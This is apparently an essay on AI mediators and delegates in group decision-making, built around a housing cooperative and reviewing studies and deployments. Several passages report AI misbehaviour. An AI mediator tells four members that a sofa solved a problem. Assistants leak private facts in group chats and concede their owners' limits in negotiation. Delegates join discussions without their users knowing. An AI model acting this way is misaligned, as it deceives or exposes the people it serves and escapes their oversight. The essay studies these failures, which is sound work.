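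If a group sets no rules of its own, the developer's rules will apply. Askell and Carlsmith name Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products as the three main kinds of principal, and give guidance on conflicts between operators and users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar "chain of command" for conflicting instructions, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as examples of sources of instructions.

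These schemes sort people by role, so they would help if the cooperative's managing agent had set up the AI and wanted something the members did not. But all five members are users. Unless whoever set up the AI has given them different authority, the schemes give all five the same standing, and the night worker is still outnumbered.

Askell and Carlsmith also ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". This right protects the night worker's choice of job and bedtime, but it doesn't settle when the crew may drill, because the pipes are within five people's purview.

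Their rule on honesty, that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, is more useful to a group because it applies to everyone without ranking anyone. A model that followed this rule could not have told four people that the sofa solved the problem. It could still have not mentioned the problem, since the rule allows withholding information as long as the model doesn't deceive.

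It is hard for a single member to correct a shared AI. Any change to its instructions affects everybody, so the members have to agree on it, and the one who wants the change usually can't see what the AI told the others. The AI's errors also affect some members more than others. Rupert would have missed either the meeting or the maintenance, while four of the other participants would have met at a time they had accepted.

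### One member's assistant in a group chat

The night worker could bring a personal assistant into the house's group chat. Its loyalties would not be divided, because it would serve only the night worker, who could correct or dismiss it without asking anyone else. But it would have read the night worker's email, calendar and perhaps medical letters, and any private detail it mentioned in the chat would reach all the neighbours at once.

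*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such assistants reveal too much, using 562 generated workplace chats in English among teams of 20. In each chat, the assistant speaks for one employee and has notes that mix practical preferences with private facts, such as health, family or immigration status. The chat ends with a reasonable question, such as who can take on extra work. A good answer uses the preference and leaves out the reason for it. With 19 colleagues and three private facts, there are 57 combinations of person and fact to consider, and one inappropriate combination is enough for a leak.

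The researchers gave each model the same material twice, once for an answer that only the person asking would see and once for an answer that the group would see. Both times, they included a note specifying who should not learn the private information. GPT-5.5 revealed that information in 14 per cent of private exchanges and 27 per cent of group ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10 per cent and 23 per cent. Six of the seven models leaked more in groups. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked more than 60 per cent of the time in both settings. Without the note, GPT-5.5 revealed the information in 49 per cent of group exchanges and Gemini in 39 per cent.

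Strict privacy instructions cut GPT-5.5's leaks from 49 to 9 per cent, but the share of its answers that used the employee's preferences fell from 82 to 66 per cent. Telling the model to reason about disclosure in explicit steps gave a better trade-off for Gemini, reducing its leaks from 39 to 18 per cent with little change in its usefulness.

To find out why models leaked information, Ruzzetti and colleagues questioned them about 200 of the chats. Small Llama models often lost track of who was in the conversation. The strongest models mostly either misjudged what was suitable for the group as a whole or answered all the questions correctly even though they had leaked the information. Better understanding alone will therefore not stop the leaks.

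A language model wrote these chats and another judged the answers, so the exact rates may not hold in real offices. The benchmark also treats every disclosure as a leak, which suits a question about shifts better than a dispute about drilling. Suppose the night worker has a heart condition that gets worse without sleep. If the assistant hides this, the neighbours see only a preference for quiet mornings. But once it reveals the condition, the night worker loses control of a medical secret, and correcting the assistant afterwards won't make the neighbours forget it. The condition is both the most private fact the assistant has and its best argument, so it ought to ask the night worker before using it.

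### People affected by someone else's assistant

The neighbours in that chat did not choose the night worker's assistant, but it reads what they write. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this situation, from a search that ran to September 2026, and identifies 118 risks. Some of the people at risk dealt with the assistant directly, because they shared an account or received its messages. Others never used it, but a note-taking program recorded them in a meeting, or somebody else's assistant could read emails that mentioned them.

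An assistant with access to one person's messages, calendar and documents can infer sensitive facts about that person's friends. In the cooperative, a neighbour's assistant might work out from old emails that the night worker is behind with the service charge, and suggest bringing this up before the vote. The night worker isn't its principal, so they would probably never learn of the inference and could not correct it if it was wrong.

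People may change their behaviour even when nothing leaks. In one of the studies, people who shared a chatbot account edited their questions, deleted their histories or moved to private accounts because the others could read what they had typed. Some users later used private questions about a quarrel against the people who had asked them. A member who wants advice on refusing the fast schedule should not have to ask on the house's account.

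Assistants can fail their owners too. Some that negotiated for one person revealed that person's limits or made concessions when the other side pressed them. Responsibility can also be hard to establish afterwards, because an action may draw on the owner's request, another person's message, something the assistant stored months earlier and its interpretation of all three.

Researchers had built or tested remedies for only 32 of the 118 risks. For another 70 they had only proposals, and for the remaining 16 they had nothing. These figures don't measure how often people come to harm, and the review did not weigh the risks against the benefits of using assistants around other people. But Chen and colleagues point out that some existing protections are weak because they rely on the owner. Guidance for wearable AI, for instance, may ask wearers to warn the people around them, who then depend on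 the goodwill of someone who gains from staying silent.

### What makes a delegate faithful

If every member sends an AI delegate to the discussion, each has a representative that works only for them. But someone has to define what it means for a delegate to represent a person well.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, consider requiring a delegate to say whatever the member would have said. They think this asks too much, because a lot of wording has no effect on the decision. Checking each remark in isolation also tells us too little, since small departures can add up over several rounds. They propose judging delegates by results. A delegate is faithful if the group's procedure leads to outcomes that are worth as much to the members, on average, as the outcomes it would have reached with the members themselves.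 The departure from this ideal is

D = max L(E[Q(x)], E[Q(y)])

where x is the outcome with the members, y is the outcome with delegates, Q scores an outcome for each member, E takes the average over possible runs, and L measures the difference. The maximum covers every procedure and every way of scoring under consideration. A perfect delegate has a D of zero.

They tested the idea on records from 2,290 people in the UK who had used the Habermas Machine's mediator. Their delegates took over the one step in which members criticise the draft statement. Delegates trained on other people's critiques could replace everyone in a group with little or no loss in predicted agreement with the final statement. Untrained delegates did clearly worse. In one example, a participant warned that too severe a wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained delegate made the same point, but the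 smaller one left out the objection and wrote that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well".

Replacing only one person in the group with an untrained delegate still lowered that person's predicted agreement, but a model's comparison of the final statements showed little difference between good delegates and bad ones. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard critiques that were unlike the others. This is a problem for judging delegates by results, because the less a person's input affects the outcome, the easier that person is to represent by that standard. If four members vote for the fast schedule, a delegate that votes for it on the night worker's behalf leads to the same result as one that votes against it. Comparing results across many procedures, as the formula requires, would distinguish the two delegates, since the night worker's vote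 would be decisive in some of them. It would still not measure the value that a dissenter may place on having objected.

Other models scored these tests. Jarrett and colleagues say the soundest test of a representative is whether people endorse it. They want people to use delegates to simulate groups when designing procedures, not to take over human responsibility for decisions.

### Delegates in use

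*Habermolt* describes a website that researchers opened, where anyone could have an AI agent as a delegate. The delegate interviews its user and keeps notes. On a schedule set by the user, it looks through the open discussions and joins those that its notes seem to cover. It then writes an opinion and ranks the proposed group statements, and it can also propose one. It can do all this without the user knowing about the discussion. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement. When the researchers wrote their report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

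The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all those delegates had substantial notes. Opinions from delegates that users ran on software of their own choice were just as similar, at 0.747, and longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The models seem to have filled gaps in their notes with their own usual answers. If so, 50 delegates may contribute far fewer than 50 independent opinions.

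The comparison rests on only 33 opinions from interviews, against 766 written without the user. People who sit through an interview on a topic may also already have more unusual views about it. A delegate could write a distinctive opinion that is wrong, so variety doesn't establish accuracy. A better test would have delegates write both kinds of opinion for the same people, then ask those people which one they would sign.

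The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the deliberations. Two language models judged whether each statement represented the participants better than a simple draft did. They also rated from 1 to 5 how easily an official could act on each statement. The site's own method was the most representative. It beat the simple draft in 62 per cent of one judge's decisive comparisons and 93 per cent of the other's, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for being actionable. Asking a single model for a specific proposal raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9. These proposals beat the simple draft in 26 per cent of one judge's comparisons and 87 per cent of the other's.

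The researchers conclude that making a statement more actionable requires making it somewhat less representative. But the loss of representativeness was large according to one judge and small according to the other, and no users rated the statements. The human ratings analysed by Dong and colleagues also give designers a reason not to assume that a statement must be vague to win support.

Users could edit anything a delegate had written for them, and a weekly email invited them to check. Only 8 of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the site's own software had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Those who made changes often toned down a claim, such as from "always" to "generally", or added a consideration the delegate had left out. One complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." Correcting the notes changed what the delegate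 wrote in future but not what it had already said in other discussions, so the users with the busiest delegates had the most to correct by hand.

### Whether busy people should send a delegate

The best argument for delegates is that many people would otherwise have no say. A delegate that brings up the night shifts, even clumsily, does more for the night worker than having no delegate at all. Voters already accept that a member of parliament will speak for them on questions they have never considered, and a delegate that represents only one person could draw on much more information about that person.

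But when a chair is empty, the others can at least see that somebody is missing. Once a delegate fills it, the four neighbours may stop looking for a time when the night worker can come. *Habermolt* similarly warns that delegates could quietly distort decisions while participation appears to be broad. The member also ends up committed to words they never considered, even though a prediction of how they would vote does not count as their vote. People send delegates because they are short of time and attention, and checking what a delegate has written takes both, so the right to correct the record helps less than it might seem to.

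The other members also bear some of the risk. If the night worker wakes up and disowns an agreement after the house has paid the contractor's deposit, the other four have lost money because they relied on it.

How much a delegate should be allowed to do depends on how much harm its mistakes could do. If it wrongly objects to the fast schedule, the others have to wait until the night worker wakes up and withdraws the objection, whereas wrongly accepting may mean the night worker loses six weeks' sleep. A delegate should therefore be much freer to object, or to ask for a day's delay, than to agree. But the others can't wait indefinitely, and the house would soon ignore a delegate that objected to everything. For small matters, such as the order in which the plumbers visit the bathrooms, the night worker could let the delegate agree to anything and never read the record.

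## How designers can set the balance

The plumbers' visits and the night worker's sleep call for very different amounts of protection. No writer discussed so far offers a test for how much a member needs, but their arguments together suggest four questions:

1. Does the matter lie in the member's private sphere?
2. Can the member leave the group cheaply?
3. Can the group reverse the decision?
4. What do the others lose if the group decides nothing?

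A member needs the most protection when a matter is private, leaving the group is hard and the decision is permanent. If delay would do serious harm, the member's interest still matters just as much, but one person may not hold everyone up for as long. In the cooperative, the pipes belong to everyone, but sleep is nearly private, and leaving means selling a flat. The house can stop the drilling after a week, though the night worker won't get that week's sleep back, and doing nothing may flood the ground floor. This supports giving the night worker a right to delay the repair briefly while the others look for a quiet room, as they would be required to do, but not a power to stop it for good.

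The questions concern only what a member should get on top of the right to refuse, which holds whatever the answers.

People who judge decisions by total welfare would drop the question about the private sphere, because they count the night worker's sleep as part of that total. Wolff would reject the question about delay, because being in a hurry gives neighbours no more right to command. He would add that people who stay in a group they could easily leave haven't promised to obey it. That is true, but being able to leave easily still limits how much a bad decision can hurt them.

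Habermas's objection is the hardest to answer. He held that people have to argue in public about what equal rights require, so a designer who decides for them what counts as private is making a decision that belongs to the group. It is therefore better for members to answer the four questions themselves, even if a designer poses them.

### Consent and a route without AI

Before the cooperative's AI opened a chat, the night worker should have known that it would pass on what they typed, that its job was to get an agreement, and that the signed draft would bind them. Telling people this takes very little effort. Asking their permission can cause more difficulty, because in a group of five one refusal could keep the AI out. Tessler and colleagues think the parties to a negotiation would have to agree to use AI before they start. They suggest the parties could use it for a first phase only and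 settle the details of high-stakes agreements by their existing methods.

A group can also give people who refuse the AI another way to take part. A neighbour could visit the night worker late in the afternoon and write down the objection. But a person would also have to add the objection to the summary, or the AI would still handle the refuser's words. A city would have to pay staff to do this work.

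Some people would want such a route. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a public discussion, three done by a human and three by an AI, assigned at random. People were less interested in taking part when an AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse. The drop in interest was small, at 0.30 points or about 0.15 standard deviations, but it was concentrated among people who saw few benefits or many risks in AI. Enthusiasts showed little or no drop. People were especially wary of AI that summarised comments, organised arguments or combined opinions, which are a mediator's main jobs, and much less wary of AI that checked facts.

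The survey respondents had only read a description, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine experiments used the system and preferred its statements to a human's. Experience may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may seldom join such experiments. If the second explanation is right, a consultation that relies on AI will attract mostly people who are comfortable with it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that this divide doesn't follow familiar ones such as education, so a city couldn't correct it by recruiting the right mix of ages and education levels. Offering a way to take part without AI therefore protects the quality of the result as well as the people who refuse to use it. The survey took place in February 2025, and attitudes may have changed since.

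### Predictions and summaries that members can check

In Fulay's experiment, people voted on a proposal before they saw the AI's predictions. Those who had given a 45-minute spoken interview could then see their own position on a scale of predicted support from 0 to 100 per cent. They could correct it with a button labelled "Disagree with prediction?" and check which parts of their interview other people would hear. Voting first is a sensible precaution, because someone who learns that they are 80 per cent likely to support a plan may go along with the estimate.

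The display as a whole increased trust, but the experiment can't show whether the button contributed. The display also didn't reliably make people more willing to talk to their opponents, since seeing other views sometimes drew attention to divisions. And a button helps only people who use it, and few of Habermolt's users used one on their delegates' opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system could ask a member a clarifying question whenever its prediction is uncertain. This would take up members' time only when the answer might matter.

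Summaries need a different kind of check. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes linking every clause of a group statement to the comments behind it. A model scores how closely the clause matches each comment. The system then rewrites the clause without a given comment. If the clause hardly changes, that comment probably had little influence on it, however similar the two look. Members could ask what became of their own comment or where a clause came from. A member of the cooperative who checked the source of "has found a solution" would have found a remark about a sofa that might work some of the time. The member could then challenge the clause and choose among two or three new wordings.

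Zaghouani puts the computing cost at about $8 for 500 participants and $800 for 50,000. Human review would grow from half an hour to more than a day over the same range. Loss of privacy is a more serious problem. In a house of five, a link to a comment about night shifts identifies its author, and people who expect others to trace their words may write less frankly. All this is still a proposal for others to build and test.

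California already uses AI to sort public comments. Its online deliberation programme, Engaged California, began with recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Residents cast 3,977 votes on policy options in that round, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. The programme then asked state employees how to make government more efficient, and 1,469 of them wrote 2,477 comments. The office's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes what happened to those comments.

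Staff had planned to rank the most popular solutions. They had an AI extract a problem and a solution from each comment so that they could count matches, but many comments contained several ideas mixed with context and feelings. So they gave up the ranking and published all the comments, sorted into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. Researchers first sorted a sample by hand, the AI labelled the rest, and engineers compared the two. When the AI couldn't place a comment, it sometimes applied all 65 labels. Staff improved the AI's instructions and labelled the remaining difficult cases themselves.

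Dropping the ranking kept the state from claiming an agreement among its employees that the comments couldn't support, but readers lost a simple list of priorities. The checks could still miss subtler errors. Anyone can spot a comment with 65 labels, but perhaps only a comment's author would notice a single label that is plausible but wrong. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that participants should see how organisers have categorised their input and be able to report mistakes. Weinberg judges that publicly sponsored consultations still largely fall short of this.

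### Stopping without agreement

If an AI keeps revising a draft until everyone signs, whoever signs last comes under the most pressure. A stopping rule can prevent this, for example by ending revisions after two rounds and reporting any remaining disagreements. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* suggests asking beforehand whether organisers have foreseen disagreement as an outcome and whether participants will accept it as legitimate.

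The best-tested design of this kind lets people deliberate without having to agree. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford platform mentioned earlier, which more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. Groups of 8 to 15 talk by video while software manages the agenda and the queue of speakers. The software also privately encourages quiet members to speak, sometimes by suggesting an argument that the group has barely discussed. Organisers poll participants separately before and after the discussion. In a randomised trial in Finland, opinions shifted about as much on the platform, without a human moderator, as in human-moderated groups, online or in person. People can evidently reconsider their views without anyone steering them towards a joint text. But the platform doesn't produce a group decision, so five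 neighbours who used it to discuss when to book a plumber would still have to vote on the date.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Its system creates AI personas for the groups a policy would affect and has them debate the policy. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and a side that doesn't reply concedes the point. If the debate doesn't settle the matter, policymakers receive each position with its reasons and likely effects. *EJAI* (2026) takes a similar approach to disputes over data centres, giving two personas the same evidence and setting out their exchange in a table.

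Such a debate could have alerted the cooperative to night shifts before anyone signed. But personas aren't members, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating debates between personas as a consultation. They also note that later steps can't recover a perspective missing from the original set of personas. KITA AI is a working demonstration, and its design doesn't show that dissenters fare better when officials use it.

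Real members can publish their dissent alongside the decision: "Drilling starts at seven. One member objects because they work nights and will lose six weeks' sleep." This shows that the member is going along with the plan without agreeing with it, and it gives the housemates a reason to reopen the question if the work overruns. But the contractor also learns that the housemates disagree, and in a group of five, the others can tell who objected. The dissenter should therefore decide whether to publish and whether to be named. The AI should at least make clear that a person raised the point, because disguised messages failed in the experiment with junior staff.

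### Vetoes and votes

Zaghouani would let a facilitator veto any text, with a written explanation. Participants could send a text back for reconsideration only if enough of them, for example 20 per cent, joined in. In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport and 12 of them want wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Any of the 12 could challenge a clause about "inclusive design", but the 12 would need 28 others to send back the whole statement. In the cooperative, the night worker makes up 20 per cent of the group and could send a text back alone. A percentage threshold gives one person a great deal of power in a small group and almost none in a large one, regardless of what that person stands to lose.

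A veto can be limited to defined matters, so that it depends on what is at stake rather than on how many people object. It could cover a member's body, medical secrets and ability to sleep at home, but not paint colours or the plumbers' route. The group has to agree on the list, and anyone with a veto can still hold out for payment. A time limit helps with matters that are only partly private. If the night worker's veto lasted two weeks, the neighbours would have to spend that time looking for a room, but one person couldn't block them all winter.

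Designers can require a human vote before any draft becomes binding, which protects members from being bound by a draft that nobody has approved. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) offers a scale for how much power such a vote has, designed for AI companies and governments that want to share decisions with the public.

| Level | What the public process does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing: the authority decides alone |
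| 1 | Informs the authority, which interprets the result |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition arises, and binds |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place |

Engaged California fits level 1. Its first statewide round, on AI and work, opened with a questionnaire from May to July 2026, followed by small group discussions (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the themes with the most support were making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use. The recommendations will "help guide policy decisions". Officials can ignore any summary at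 this level, which limits the damage a bad one can do but also means a good one may have no effect. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that AI-assisted listening needs a clear connection to decisions that matter.

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, making the result binding commits everyone to a poor decision. Their scale also measures how much power passes from an authority to a group, not how well each member is protected from the group. For example, four neighbours with a binding vote can do more harm to the fifth than a managing agent who only consults the group.

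The ballot should include the status quo and at least one rival plan, because members who are offered only one AI draft can refuse it but can't choose anything else. Zaghouani suggests having a random group of participants review the draft before everyone votes, and requiring a minimum turnout for the vote. The review takes extra time, and low turnout could leave the group without a decision. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports on fieldwork with the Taiwanese consultation scheme vTaiwan, where most participants agreed that combining voting with deliberation made results more convincing. Their agreement doesn't show that the decisions were better.

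### A hospital, a city and an office

The same four questions lead to different safeguards in different groups, such as a care team choosing a treatment for cancer of the voice box, a city consulting on a transport plan, or a team at work setting its hours.

| | Patient's treatment | City transport plan | Team's working hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private sphere | The patient's own body | Mostly public | Partly private: hours affect family life |
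| Leaving | Hard for someone who is ill | Means moving house | Means changing jobs |
| Reversing | Impossible after surgery | Easy for buses, hard for tunnels | Easy |
| Deciding nothing | Harms mainly the patient | Harms everyone who travels | Leaves the old hours in place |

In the hospital, three specialists want to remove the voice box of a patient who is a teacher. A fourth thinks drugs and radiation could save it at a somewhat higher risk. The patient needs a veto over surgery with no time limit, even when delay is dangerous, because the patient bears that danger. The veto doesn't oblige a doctor to give a treatment that the doctor considers harmful. Published dissent is especially important here, because if the AI reports only that "the team recommends surgery and the patient is concerned about speech", the patient may never learn that one specialist favours the other treatment. If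 the patient is unconscious and waiting could be fatal, someone has to decide without their consent. A prediction of what the patient would want may then be useful evidence, provided the family can trace it to things the patient said.

Weinberg imagines a city receiving 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of them about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might group these under "community impact" or omit them. Nobody should have a personal veto over bus routes, and a threshold wouldn't help the 200 because they are only 2 per cent of the total. The layered method that Tessler and colleagues propose would need a thousand tables of ten. With random seating, about five in six of the 200 would have nobody else from their group at the table. Seating them together would give them twenty tables of their own, but they would lose the chance to persuade anyone else, and their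 tables would still be only 2 per cent of the next round.

The city could instead have every table pass up both its common ground and its objections, with a count of the people who raised each objection. The final report could then show the council that 200 people across different tables had raised the same problem, even if nobody else agreed with them. Both the layers and this addition still need testing. Meanwhile, the council could try out the bus routes, which it can change later, and hold back the tunnel for fuller discussion and a separate vote.

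In the office, seven people want to work from ten to six, and the eighth has to collect a child at four. Waiting does little harm and the team can easily change its mind, so a month's trial makes sense. The old hours should return automatically unless the team votes again, so that the majority has to act to keep the new ones. Consent needs more care than in the other two cases, because refusing an employer's AI may count against an employee. People should be able to raise objections through someone outside their line of management and then vote in secret. Since models leak private facts more often in group chats, the AI should also ask employees before it mentions their children.

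### Who should choose the settings

By default, the developer sets the balance between individual autonomy and collective interests. Developers understand their systems best, but they choose for thousands of groups they will never meet. Weinberg objects that private companies decide which voices to highlight and how to frame trade-offs, without any democratic mandate. The convenor, who sets up the process, knows the group and can answer to it, but often wants a particular result. For example, a hospital might need the bed, a manager might need someone at the desk at five, or a city might have already paid for the plans.

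The members have the best claim, because they have to live with the decision. But a majority could vote away the very safeguards that a minority needs, and even a vote on the settings requires a rule for counting it. Zaghouani's answer is a "deliberation constitution" that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on before the discussion. It would set limits on the weights in the formula that scores each draft:

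α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

*Endorsement* is predicted support, *coverage* is how well the draft reflects the main clusters of opinion, *diversity* is how well it reflects minority opinions, and *erasure* is how much important criticism it leaves out. Facilitators could give more weight to diversity early on and to endorsement near the end, but only within the limits. Otherwise, a convenor in a hurry could raise α late in the process and get a popular draft that omits an important criticism.

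It seems best to divide control of the settings among developers, the convenor and members. Developers should fix a few that no group has good reason to remove: the AI doesn't deceive members, doesn't sign for them, and keeps a record they can inspect. The convenor should announce which decision is open and what the result will bind, since only the convenor can keep that promise. Members should choose the rest before they know whom the next dispute will hurt. Five neighbours can all sign the rules, while a city could ask a panel chosen by lot to set them. The panel would also need independent testers, because residents can't tell by looking whether a summariser drops minority comments. Weinberg would bar from public use any tool that protects such comments less well than human summarisers do.

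If the five can't agree on the settings, they can leave the AI out and find an evening when everyone is home.
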